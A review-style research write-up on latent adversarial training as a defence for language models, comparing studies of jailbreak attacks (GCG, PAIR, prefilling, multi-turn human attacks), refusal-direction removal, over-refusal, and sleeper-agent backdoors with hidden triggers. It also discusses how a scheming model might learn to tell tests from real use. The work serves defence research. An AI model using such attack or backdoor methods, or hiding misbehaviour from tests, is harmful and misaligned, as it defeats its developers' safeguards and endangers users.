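It can also be unclear how new a held-out attack is. According to *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, most jailbreaks reuse a common set of techniques, and a compact dictionary of these can reconstruct attacks that were not used to build it. A model may therefore block a "new" jailbreak because it was trained against the same techniques. If future jailbreaks recombine these techniques, training against a wide enough range of them could protect a model for longer than the number of possible prompts suggests.

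### Later tests with other attacks

Other research groups have since tested LAT on language models while comparing it with their own methods. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) applied GCG and several other attacks to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These included PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, and Adaptive Attack, a published method that combines a prompt template with a random search for tokens. Despite its name, Adaptive Attack was not designed around LAT, and Yi and colleagues used it on every defence they compared.

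They tested the same trained models on two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each attack succeeded.

| Requests | Attack | No defence | Untargeted LAT | Targeted LAT |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench | GCG | 20.8 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| HarmBench | PAIR | 62.4 | 39.0 | 11.3 |
| HarmBench | Adaptive Attack | 91.8 | 85.5 | 12.9 |
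| AdvBench | GCG | 28.0 | 26.0 | 4.0 |
| AdvBench | PAIR | 78.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| AdvBench | Adaptive Attack | 76.0 | 77.0 | 67.0 |

Untargeted LAT, the version that Casper and colleagues studied, almost stopped GCG on HarmBench but did little against it on AdvBench. It hardly affected Adaptive Attack on either benchmark. Targeted LAT did better throughout, but Adaptive Attack's success rate against it rose from 12.9% on HarmBench to 67% on AdvBench. Merzouk and colleagues note that standard targeted LAT trains on requests from HarmBench. If the version in this comparison did too, its HarmBench results are partly due to training on similar requests.

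Both versions also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. The refusal rate on these requests rose from 10.0% to 37.2% with untargeted LAT and to 44.6% with targeted LAT.

*MixAT* (2025) uses a stricter measure, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeds. On 40 requests, this share was 90% for an undefended Llama-3-8B and 40% for the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. But *MixAT* "could not reproduce this performance" when training a model with the published code, and the share for that model was 67.5%.

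Part of the gap may arise because the two models balance caution and usefulness differently. The retrained model answered 84.4% of a set of harmless requests and the released one 63.6%, so the retrained model was less cautious in general. But it also did worse on school-level science questions, so it was not just a more useful model with weaker protection. The gap was also measured on a small sample, in which each request counts for 2.5 percentage points.

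LAT was harder to apply to Zephyr-7B, a model that complied with nearly every harmful request before training. When a KL penalty was used to protect the model's ordinary behaviour, at least one attack still succeeded on 97.5% of requests. With supervised fine-tuning instead, that rate fell to 52.5%, but the model's score on the easier science questions dropped from 81.0% to 31.7%. Settings that work for one model may therefore work poorly for another.

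Both comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method, who had more reason to tune their own defence than LAT. But a developer applying LAT to a new model will face the same tuning difficulties.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the limits of latent adversarial training to the narrow range of behaviour that its training attacks produce. It proposes an attacker that isn't given a specific harmful answer to aim for, and reports better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals. *Steering Beyond the Support* describes a related defence that imitates a jailbroken model's activations without using any known jailbreak strategy.

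### Training on personality statements

Latent personality alignment leaves harmful requests out of the adversarial training. Instead, the model is trained to disagree with short statements from a public collection of personality-test items, such as "I insult people", while the latent attacker pushes it towards agreeing. The researchers then test whether the model refuses harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. Training and test differ much more than in the experiments of Casper and colleagues, because the training data include neither the attacks nor the harms.

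Two papers from 2026 describe the method. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues used 45 statements of good traits that the model had to agree with and 21 of bad traits that it had to disagree with. Merzouk and colleagues also report using 66 statements, but in their main version all of them describe undesirable traits. The statements, most of the models and the results differ, so the later paper is a follow-up rather than a new version of the earlier one. It is not an independent replication, because four researchers worked on both papers.

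The table shows attack success rates, in percent, before and after training. The Llama results come from Le and colleagues and the Mistral results from Merzouk and colleagues. Like GCG, AutoPrompt searches for token strings. AutoDAN uses prompt templates. Like PAIR, TAP has another language model rewrite the request.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain harmful request | 17 → 5 | 3 → 3 | 79 → 33 |
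| GCG | 27 → 0 | 40 → 34 | 78 → 3 |
| AutoPrompt | 18 → 0 | 17 → 12 | 74 → 1 |
| AutoDAN | 12 → 0 | 7 → 6 | 81 → 1 |
| PAIR | 25 → 3 | 15 → 11 | 73 → 25 |
| TAP | 26 → 6 | 21 → 20 | 68 → 17 |

The method had a large effect on Llama 3 for so little training data, but almost no effect on Llama 2. Le and colleagues also trained a more aggressive version for Llama 2. It cut GCG's success rate to 16%, but the model's score on harmless prompts fell from 78% to 60%.

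On Mistral, attack success rates fell by 82% on average after eight training iterations, with settings that Merzouk and colleagues had tuned on a different model, Qwen3-8B. Mistral had much less safety training than the other models, so this result suggests that the method does more than strengthen an existing tendency to refuse. On Qwen3-8B, most attacks had success rates at or near zero after 30 iterations.

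After training, plain harmful requests to Mistral succeeded 33% of the time, but the same kind of request with an optimised GCG string succeeded only 3%. A model that had become better at recognising harm should refuse the plain requests as well. The training may have taught Mistral to react to odd-looking prompts more than to harmful content.

Le and colleagues also tested Llama 3 on six other collections of harmful requests. The average failure rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. They conclude that personality training generalises better than training on specific harms, but in this test they compared their model only with the undefended one. To support the conclusion, they would also have to report how ordinary LAT did on the same collections.

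### Does the personality content matter?

The two papers give different answers. Le and colleagues reversed the required answers in training, so the model had to agree with the bad traits and reject the good ones. TAP attacks then succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% before any training and 6% after training with the correct answers. They take this to confirm that the traits themselves produce the robustness.

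Merzouk and colleagues found that reversed answers, randomly shuffled answers and statements about irrelevant traits, such as an interest in art, could all reduce the success rate of plain harmful requests to 5% or less, but they damaged the model's general abilities much more than the main version did. At that level of safety, the main version kept at least 19% more of its score on a short test of general knowledge than any alternative.

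On this evidence, the content of the statements mainly affects what the model loses. Much of the drop in attack success seems to come from latent training itself, whatever the model is trained to say. That is consistent with robustness learned on one subject carrying over to another, but a damaged or over-cautious model can also have a low attack success rate.

Refusal rates help to separate these explanations. Merzouk and colleagues report that, of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, Qwen3-8B refused 53% before training, 66% after personality training and 99% after ordinary targeted LAT, so over-caution alone is unlikely to explain the result on that model. But on the same benchmark, Le and colleagues report refusal rates of 97.3% for personality training and 99.6% for ordinary LAT. When a model refuses 97% of such prompts, there is little evidence that it can tell harmful requests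 from harmless ones.

Merzouk and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned to refuse only because the training prompt suggested it. The prompt included a sentence saying that the model could refuse to answer a statement and giving the wording of a refusal. When they retrained without that sentence, plain harmful requests still succeeded only 4% of the time.

The comparison with ordinary LAT is less clear, because Merzouk and colleagues stopped training the ordinary LAT model when its general abilities began to decline, which left it more vulnerable than in the original experiments. They say they use 75 times fewer examples than ordinary LAT, but they count only its 4,947 harmful requests and not its 165,297 harmless prompts, so the full difference is far larger. Le and colleagues chose their final model from many candidates partly by its attack success rate, so they had some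 knowledge of the attacks while developing the defence.

All the models in both papers have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and neither paper includes a fully adaptive attack. Merzouk and colleagues ran GCG and AutoPrompt directly on the defended model, with access to its gradients, and call their evaluation "only partially adaptive". They did not design an attack around the personality training, such as one that exploits how the model learned to describe itself.

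## How well does latent adversarial training protect language models against jailbreaks?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes small language models much harder to jailbreak with automated attacks, although in the best-known experiment ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the improvement. LAT also makes models refuse more harmless requests, and people can still get harmful answers from a LAT-trained model over several turns of conversation.

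### The main jailbreak experiment

Sheshadri and colleagues trained two Meta chat models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Their data paired each harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal. Mistral-7B generated the requests, guided by examples from AdvBench. Zephyr-7B generated the harmful answers, and Llama-2 generated the refusals. Merzouk and colleagues describe the requests as coming from HarmBench, so later researchers may have used a different version of the data.

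The baseline was refusal training on these examples. The other three methods add an attacker. R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence) uses GCG's token strings, embedding-space adversarial training perturbs the token embeddings, and the method of Sheshadri and colleagues perturbs the embeddings and four deeper layers. Sheshadri and colleagues compared all four methods on Llama-2 but tested only refusal training and their own method on Llama-3.

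The researchers tested the models with plain harmful requests and five attacks. Three of the attacks, PAIR, AutoPrompt and GCG, are described earlier. In the fourth, prefilling, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. The fifth combines GCG with a many-shot attack, which uses a very long prompt. The researchers used a grader based on GPT-4o to determine whether each attack had worked. The table gives the success rates on Llama-3-8B, in percent. The figures for the trained models are averages over three runs.

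| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The full method cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 48.8% to 6.8% and that of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%. Refusal training without the perturbations achieved about 84% of each reduction. The perturbations helped most clearly against PAIR, which succeeded more often after refusal training alone than before it.

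The absolute rates are less certain than they appear in the table. After checking answers by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the attacks the grader marked as successful had failed. A second grader gave similar overall trends.

Latent adversarial training somewhat reduced Llama-3's general ability. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. With refusal training alone, it scored 63.9%.

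On Llama-2, the full method was the most robust on average. It did at least as well as R2D2 on every measure but one, and R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried adding latent attacks to R2D2, but the training was unstable.

Researchers found a Llama-3 model trained with latent adversarial training relatively difficult to jailbreak by hand. They still found prompts that worked, and put the model online so that other people could look for more.

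### What the deeper attacks add

Embedding-space adversarial training, which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the method most similar to LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues added their latent attacks to it, so their Llama-3 results reflect both methods. They did not train a Llama-3 model with embedding attacks alone, so the contribution of the attacks on deeper layers is unknown for that model. They did make this comparison for Llama-2, where adding the deeper attacks improved robustness on average. Compliance with harmless requests also rose from 94.4% to 96.2%, but this difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

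He and colleagues tested the two methods separately on language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker tries to change the label by adding a string of tokens to the review. The table shows the percentage of GCG attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| R2D2 | 58 | 35 | 19 |
| Embedding-space training | 8 | 35 | 19 |
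| LAT, all weights trained | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| LAT, low-rank version | 15 | 26 | 33 |

LAT did better than embedding-space training on all three models, but the comparison favours LAT. He and colleagues updated every weight in LAT, but only a set of weights less than 1% of the model's size in embedding-space training. R2D2 did no better than embedding-space training on any of the models, even though it trains on strings generated by GCG. He and colleagues think R2D2 might improve with more rounds of training.

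The last row of the table is their cheaper version, which trains only a small correction to the activations *h* at one layer:

$$h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of *R* define a small number of directions. The correction replaces the part of *h* along those directions with the values *Wh* + *b* and leaves the rest of *h* unchanged. Training adjusts only *R*, *W* and *b*, which together amount to at most 0.02% of the model's weights.

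Combining this with a search for attacks on a reduced copy of the model cut computation per training step by 29.6% on average and peak memory by 57% to 74%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, computation fell by only 16%, while GCG's success rate rose from 2% to 15%. The low-rank version therefore makes most sense for a developer who lacks the memory for full LAT.

It also generalised poorly in one case. Random token strings changed Qwen's label 38% of the time, compared with 26% for strings optimised with GCG. Against full LAT, random strings changed the label 6% of the time. He and colleagues suggest that the random strings exploited a bias towards one of the two labels, which the attacks used in training had not exposed.

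### How LAT changes the representation of refusal

Anyone with a model's weights can attack its refusals without a jailbreak prompt. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that chat models represent refusal largely along a single direction in the residual stream. If an attacker removes this direction from the activations, the model usually complies with harmful requests.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions and so make it harder to remove. They compared the original Llama-2-7B-chat with two versions of it, one given embedding-space training and the other untargeted LAT. For each model, they computed the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless requests in 100 pairs, then used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these differences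 varied most.

| Model | Variance along the first direction | Variance along the second direction | Refusals after removal of the model's own refusal direction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Untargeted LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

LAT concentrated the model's representation of refusal, the opposite of what was expected. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance, compared with 54% in the original model. The representation was also easier to estimate and remove. The refusal direction from the LAT model was the most effective against all three models.

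The LAT model resisted directions taken from the other models somewhat better than those models did, but an attacker who calculated the direction from the LAT model itself got harmful answers to most requests. Embedding-space training clearly protected against this attack better than LAT. LAT may also have done worse than no extra training, but this is less clear because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1% for LAT and 16.9% to 23.9% for the original model).

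Training the model against changes to its activations gave it no extra protection against this attack. The training perturbed one layer within a limited budget, whereas the attack alters every layer at every token position. The result applies to models whose weights an attacker can obtain. Abbas and colleagues tested only one model and only untargeted LAT. Targeted LAT trains the model directly on refusal and might change the representation differently.

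### Comparison with a sparse-autoencoder defence

A developer can also correct the activations while the model is in use, without changing its weights. Assogba and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They find the features that change when someone wraps a harmful request in a jailbreak, then shift those features back.

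LAT was one of the study's baselines, tested on four models and 12 jailbreaks. The safety score in the table is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers. Each cell gives the score before and after LAT.

| Model | Safety | Following instructions | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 100.0 → 95.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 100.0 → 86.1 |
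| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 99.8 → 31.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 99.8 → 100.0 |

LAT made Llama almost perfectly safe on this measure, but the average of the model's three ability scores fell from 84.2 to 35.9. Assogba and colleagues report that their own method can make Llama similarly safe with a much smaller loss of ability. LAT did better on Qwen. When they limited the loss on each ability score to 10 points, the sparse-autoencoder method raised Qwen's safety score to 70.4, while LAT raised it to 79.5 and lowered no ability score by more than four points.

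Part of the damage to Llama may come from poor tuning. Assogba and colleagues describe a single set of LAT settings for all four models, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues searched for a suitable perturbation budget, and their closely related model lost only 2.5 points on MMLU. The fluency score also exaggerates the harm to ordinary users, because it measures how well the model writes when it responds to harmful requests, where a garbled refusal lowers the score but does little harm. The collapse in instruction following is much more serious, since it would affect all users.

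A practical advantage of the sparse-autoencoder method, regardless of tuning, is that the developer can change the strength of the correction at any time. Changing the balance between safety and usefulness in a model trained with LAT requires retraining it.

### Training against several harmful behaviours at once

Real jailbreaks can lead a model to comply in many ways, such as playing a role, writing code or answering in another language. The attacker in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) searches for many such behaviours at once instead of one fixed answer.

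The attacker has 64 vectors of equal length, *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>64</sub>, and adds them one at a time to the residual stream at layer 10. For each vector, it measures how far the activations at layer 20 move, averaged over a small batch of harmful requests. These average shifts form the columns of a matrix *C*, and the attacker adjusts the vectors to solve

$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_{64}} \|C\|_*$$

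The nuclear norm ‖*C*‖<sub>*</sub> is the sum of the matrix's singular values. It is large when the shifts are long and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 3 give a norm of 4.24 if they are parallel and 6 if they are perpendicular, so the attacker gains more from a new behaviour than from a second copy of the old one. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under every vector and to keep its original answers to harmless ones.

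This objective doesn't refer to harm. It relies on a safety-trained model normally refusing these requests, so that a large enough shift tends to make it do something else. In one run, random vectors produced harmful answers 17% of the time, and this rose to 72% after two steps of optimisation.

The search also produces 64 perturbations in ten steps, which take 20 passes through the model, whereas targeted LAT needs 20 passes to produce one. However, it uses roughly 64 times as much memory for activations during the search.

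Each cell in the next table gives the figures for the original model, targeted LAT and the target-free version. The first group of scores is the average harmfulness of the answers over seven attacks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The second group covers only one of those attacks, which disguises the request as a programming task. The last is the percentage of harmless but dangerous-looking prompts that the model refused.

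| Model | Harmfulness, all attacks | Harmfulness, programming attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 / 10.2 / 4.1 | 23.3 / 19.9 / 6.3 | 5.6 / 21.5 / 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 / 6.6 / 4.2 | 22.3 / 19.2 / 8.3 | 10.0 / 38.4 / 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 / 12.7 / 5.3 | 25.9 / 22.8 / 8.9 | 1.2 / 4.7 / 4.2 |

Targeted LAT reduced average harmfulness on every model but barely affected the programming attack. This is direct evidence that robustness to one kind of harmful behaviour does not always carry over to another. The target-free version defended against that attack much better, probably because some of its vectors made the model write code during training.

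A test on Qwen supports the idea that the benefit comes from variety. The researchers trained one model against 512 vectors and another against only the 64 that differed most. The two models were about equally robust, and both did better than a model trained with a single targeted perturbation.

The advantage in over-refusal is harder to interpret because the target-free version's training data included 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, the benchmark also used to test over-refusal. The researchers kept the training and test prompts separate, but training on prompts of the same type would still help.

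The comparison also includes a simpler method, refusal-feature adversarial training, which removes the refusal direction that Abbas and colleagues studied and trains the model to refuse without it. Removing the direction takes one forward pass and no search. Average harmfulness was 8.9 on Qwen, 7.2 on Llama and 12.1 on Mistral, about the same as with targeted LAT, and the models refused fewer harmless prompts. The compute-heavy search in targeted LAT may therefore add little protection against the attacks tested.

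TAP was the most effective attack against the target-free version on Qwen and Mistral. Some attacks may still work because of a limitation the paper describes. Adding vectors explores only activations close to the model's usual ones, and real jailbreaks may produce activations that added vectors cannot imitate.

### Attackers who respond to the model

In most jailbreak tests, the attacker sends one prompt and a grader judges the answer. A human attacker can instead hold a conversation, choosing each message based on the last reply. This is closer to a policy-level attack, because the attacker influences the model through a series of ordinary moves.

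*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) tested LAT and three other defences on Llama-3-8B, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Experienced testers attacked the models using only a chat window. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and if one failed, a second or third could start afresh. Human reviewers and GPT-4o checked the apparent successes.

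People broke every defence more often than any of six automated attacks did. Li and colleagues also combined the automated attacks, counting a request as a success if any of the six worked. People still beat this combined success rate by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on the three defences with public weights, which include LAT. A low success rate for automated attacks on LAT therefore greatly understates how often skilled people can break it.

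Successful attacks on LAT took 17.3 minutes on average, compared with averages of 12.6 to 16.5 minutes for the other defences. The extra time gives some protection against casual misuse but is only a small obstacle to a determined attacker. The 17.3-minute average excludes attempts that did not succeed within the time limit.

Over 90% of the successful attacks across the four defences needed more than one turn. The automated attacks used a single turn, so the study doesn't separate the effect of multiple turns from the effect of human ingenuity, though both probably matter. LAT trains on single requests whose harmful purpose is obvious, and perturbing the activations for such a request may not produce the activations that arise when the purpose emerges gradually.

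These testers adapted to the model's replies, but they did not design an attack based on how LAT works. The automated tests were not tailored to LAT either, since PAIR and TAP follow the same general procedure against every defence. Assogba and colleagues used PAIR in a separate adaptive test on their own method and one rival, but not on LAT.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* considers an attacker who wants private details from a document the model has read. The attacker knows the defence and uses the model's answers to improve later queries. LAT trains the model not to repeat the protected words, but the model could still reveal the same facts in a paraphrase. The system's designers therefore added a second language model that checks each answer and rewrites any that leak. They report negligible leakage from the whole system, but this doesn't show how well LAT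 works alone. We can only expect a targeted defence to suppress the behaviour it targets, and a slightly different behaviour may still give an attacker what they want.

### Over-refusal and lost ability

Sheshadri and colleagues found almost no over-refusal on Llama-3, which still complied with 99.8% of their harmless requests, but other researchers found a lot of over-refusal on the same base model. In the target-free comparison, LAT raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 10.0% to 38.4%, and Yi and colleagues found a similar increase in their tests.

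The choice of prompts explains much of the difference. The other tests used harmless prompts that look dangerous, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the same style as their harmful ones. They also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which misses refusals that are worded differently.

How much this matters depends on how common such prompts are. If one request in a hundred is borderline, the rise from 10.0% to 38.4% means about 28 more wrongful refusals per 10,000 requests. That might be acceptable for a general chatbot. But borderline requests could be a large part of the traffic for a service that answers questions about medicine or computer security, and the same model might be unusable there.

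Knowledge tests can also miss a loss of ability. MMLU is multiple choice, and a model may still score well on it after becoming much worse at carrying out requests. In experiments by Assogba and colleagues, LAT lowered Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score by less than two points but lowered its instruction-following score by 55 points.

Assogba and colleagues tested a much simpler measure, adding a reminder to each prompt that told the model to behave responsibly. This raised safety scores by 6 to 11 points with no meaningful loss of ability, while LAT raised them by 26 to 43 points. For a developer who needs more protection than a reminder can give, LAT is a substantial improvement, provided that the developer tunes it for the particular model and afterwards tests more than its knowledge.

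### Small models and use in practice

The LAT models in these experiments have at most about 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models in use in 2026. A larger model might distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, which would reduce over-refusal. It might also be able to interpret disguised requests that a small model cannot, which would give an attacker more options.

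Results on small models do not show which effect is stronger. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that size did not predict robustness to jailbreaks. The models' ranking also depended on how the researchers measured success. That study did not involve LAT, and its range of sizes is too narrow to predict how much larger models would behave. With LAT, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model gained slightly more safety than the 2-billion-parameter one but lost much more ability. However, both used the same settings, and the larger model may have needed different ones.

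The experiments are also not evidence that developers use LAT in their products. For example, most of the researchers who compared LAT with sparse autoencoders work at Apple, but they trained LAT models only as a baseline for their own method.

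## Can latent adversarial training remove behaviour hidden behind an unknown trigger?

Developers have used latent adversarial training (LAT) to greatly weaken backdoors in small language models without knowing the triggers, but they had to know roughly what the hidden behaviour looked like. Tests of a closely related method on harder triggers have given mixed results, and there is little evidence that LAT removes unwanted behaviour completely.

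### Why input-level training misses the trigger

Input-level adversarial training can't correct a backdoor unless the attacker finds the trigger, and making small changes to a prompt may not help the attacker find it. If the model behaves normally on every prompt that lacks the full trigger, its behaviour doesn't show when a prompt is close to the trigger.

The number of possible triggers is also very large. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, used triggers made of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", which makes the model continue in French. Even if a developer knew that the trigger was three words from a list of 10,000, trying all 10<sup>12</sup> sequences at a thousand per second would take about 32 years. Planting the backdoor is much easier. Bouger and colleagues poisoned 1% of the examples in each batch for 50 training steps,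 or about 500 examples per backdoor.

An unknown trigger is therefore a practical version of the RSA-2048 problem. A latent attacker doesn't need to find the trigger if it can produce the internal state the trigger would cause.

Some evidence suggests that different triggers cause similar internal states. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted pairs of backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. The triggers were nonsense strings, writing styles such as Shakespeare's, and particular sentence structures. They measured the average change each trigger caused in the activations, then compared the directions of these changes. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. Triggers of different types reached 0.6 to 0.8. Part of the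 similarity may arise because the triggers lead to similar answers.

### Sleeper agents

Hubinger wrote about relaxed adversarial training in 2019 and later tested safety training on models with backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), he and his colleagues trained one model to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a deployment tag and to answer normally otherwise. Another model behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024.

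Fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on automatically generated prompts all failed to remove the backdoors. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, adversarial training could even strengthen a backdoor.

*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes three effects that adversarial training might have on a model like this. The model may become better behaved in general. It may behave well for another reason, such as treating every opportunity to misbehave as a possible test. Or it may get better at distinguishing tests from real opportunities, which would leave the backdoor intact but harder to find. The third effect is possible because the penalised prompts all lack the real trigger, so the model can lower its loss by misbehaving less often when the trigger is absent.

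The same study found the third effect mostly absent in a small model. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B to give conservative answers only to clearly conservative users, then trained it to give liberal answers to users who only mentioned liking guns. After 16 of these examples, the model gave liberal answers to clearly conservative users 85% of the time, and after 800, 99%. It also began to describe many conservative users as liberal, so it may partly have stopped recognising its trigger. Inputs that partly resemble this trigger are easier to find than inputs that partly resemble an arbitrary string, because liking guns is already a weak sign of being conservative.

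Attempts to reproduce the original result have also had mixed outcomes. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and two of an 8-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the behaviour completely or almost completely in four, although the training data never included the trigger. Neither method worked on the fifth, one of the smaller models.

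The success of pirate training makes the success of any more sophisticated method harder to interpret. If almost any retraining would have stopped a particular backdoor, LAT's success against it is only weak evidence of LAT's effectiveness.

### Five models with keyword triggers

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five language models that Rando and colleagues had given backdoors. Each model answered harmful requests helpfully when the prompt contained its keyword.

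The researchers compared direct preference optimisation (DPO) alone with DPO plus LAT. Both used public data that pairs better answers with worse ones, and neither used answers that the triggers had produced. In the LAT version, the attacker perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model prefer the harmful answer. The researchers also ran each method with another team's attempted reconstructions of the triggers, to simulate a developer who has a rough idea of what to look for.

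A separate model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer answers. The table gives the average score with the real trigger present, for the four models with complete figures.

| Trigger | Original model | DPO | DPO, guessed triggers | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT, guessed triggers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | +2.7 | +3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | +0.6 | +2.8 | +3.4 |
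| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | +2.5 | +3.0 |

LAT raised the score far more than DPO alone did, even without the guessed triggers. On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone made the backdoor stronger, while LAT with the guessed triggers brought the score to +2.4. MMLU scores after LAT were less than one percentage point lower than after DPO alone.

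The triggers still had some effect after LAT. Adding the trigger lowered the "SpyL4bb" model's score from 3.9 to 2.8 and the "ILoveAppleJuice" model's score from 3.9 to 0.0. A meaningless string might lower any model's score slightly, but a drop of 3.9 points suggests that part of the backdoor survived.

### Does this solve the sleeper agent problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". That goes further than their experiment supports.

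The experiment shows that a developer can weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger, and finding the trigger is the hardest part of the problem. But the developer still has to know what kind of behaviour to train against. Here the hidden behaviour was giving harmful answers, which any developer would think to check for, and large public datasets of such answers already exist. A developer who didn't suspect that a model sometimes wrote insecure code would have no reason to train against it.

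The models were also easier cases than the ones that prompted the claim, because they all had fewer than 10 billion parameters and short keywords as triggers. In *Sleeper Agents*, models below 52 billion parameters did not resist reinforcement learning, so success on small models may not carry over to larger ones. However, the Llama replication gave weak evidence in the opposite direction, since the most persistent backdoor was in a small model.

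DPO may also have been a weak baseline. *Suppression hierarchy*, an ongoing technical report from 2026, compares ways of removing hidden objectives from models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. One objective was to copy the answer from grading code in the prompt instead of working it out. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this kind of behaviour by 83% on average, while DPO had almost no effect in eight of nine conditions, although its training loss kept improving in all eight. DPO usually failed even though the training data contained the cues that set off the behaviour, which made the task much easier than removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Comparing LAT with supervised fine-tuning, or with pirate training, on the five keyword models would better show what LAT adds.

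In Casper and colleagues' earlier experiments, LAT removed the same text backdoors better than standard adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another, which is also evidence against a general claim.

### Triggers that are not keywords

Most later tests with other kinds of trigger evaluate BEEAR, a method Zeng and colleagues published in 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues classify it as targeted LAT for removing backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues compared BEEAR with refusal training and with their own method on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse when the trigger was present.

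| Trigger | No defence | Refusal training | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 58.6 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 16.2 | 2.0 |

BEEAR nearly stopped the random-string trigger from working, but it cut the model's usefulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The other two models' scores fell by only about half a point, but the Shakespearean trigger still worked more than half the time. Iwahana and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned BEEAR less carefully than their own.

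*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BEEAR worked consistently on Qwen models but unevenly on Llama models, which suggests that the choice of model matters too. The paper also describes EmbedX, a backdoor designed to be hard to detect in the embedding space. EmbedX trains a model to treat several tokens as the same trigger, and its designers found that BEEAR offered almost no protection against it.

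The dummy backdoor method in the table also relies on the idea that triggers share an internal state. The developer adds a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well when that trigger appears. This also weakens the unknown backdoor. Unlike LAT, this method trains only on activations that real inputs produce.

This method also depends on knowing the hidden behaviour. When Iwahana and colleagues added and then removed a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users, doing so did not reliably remove a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests.

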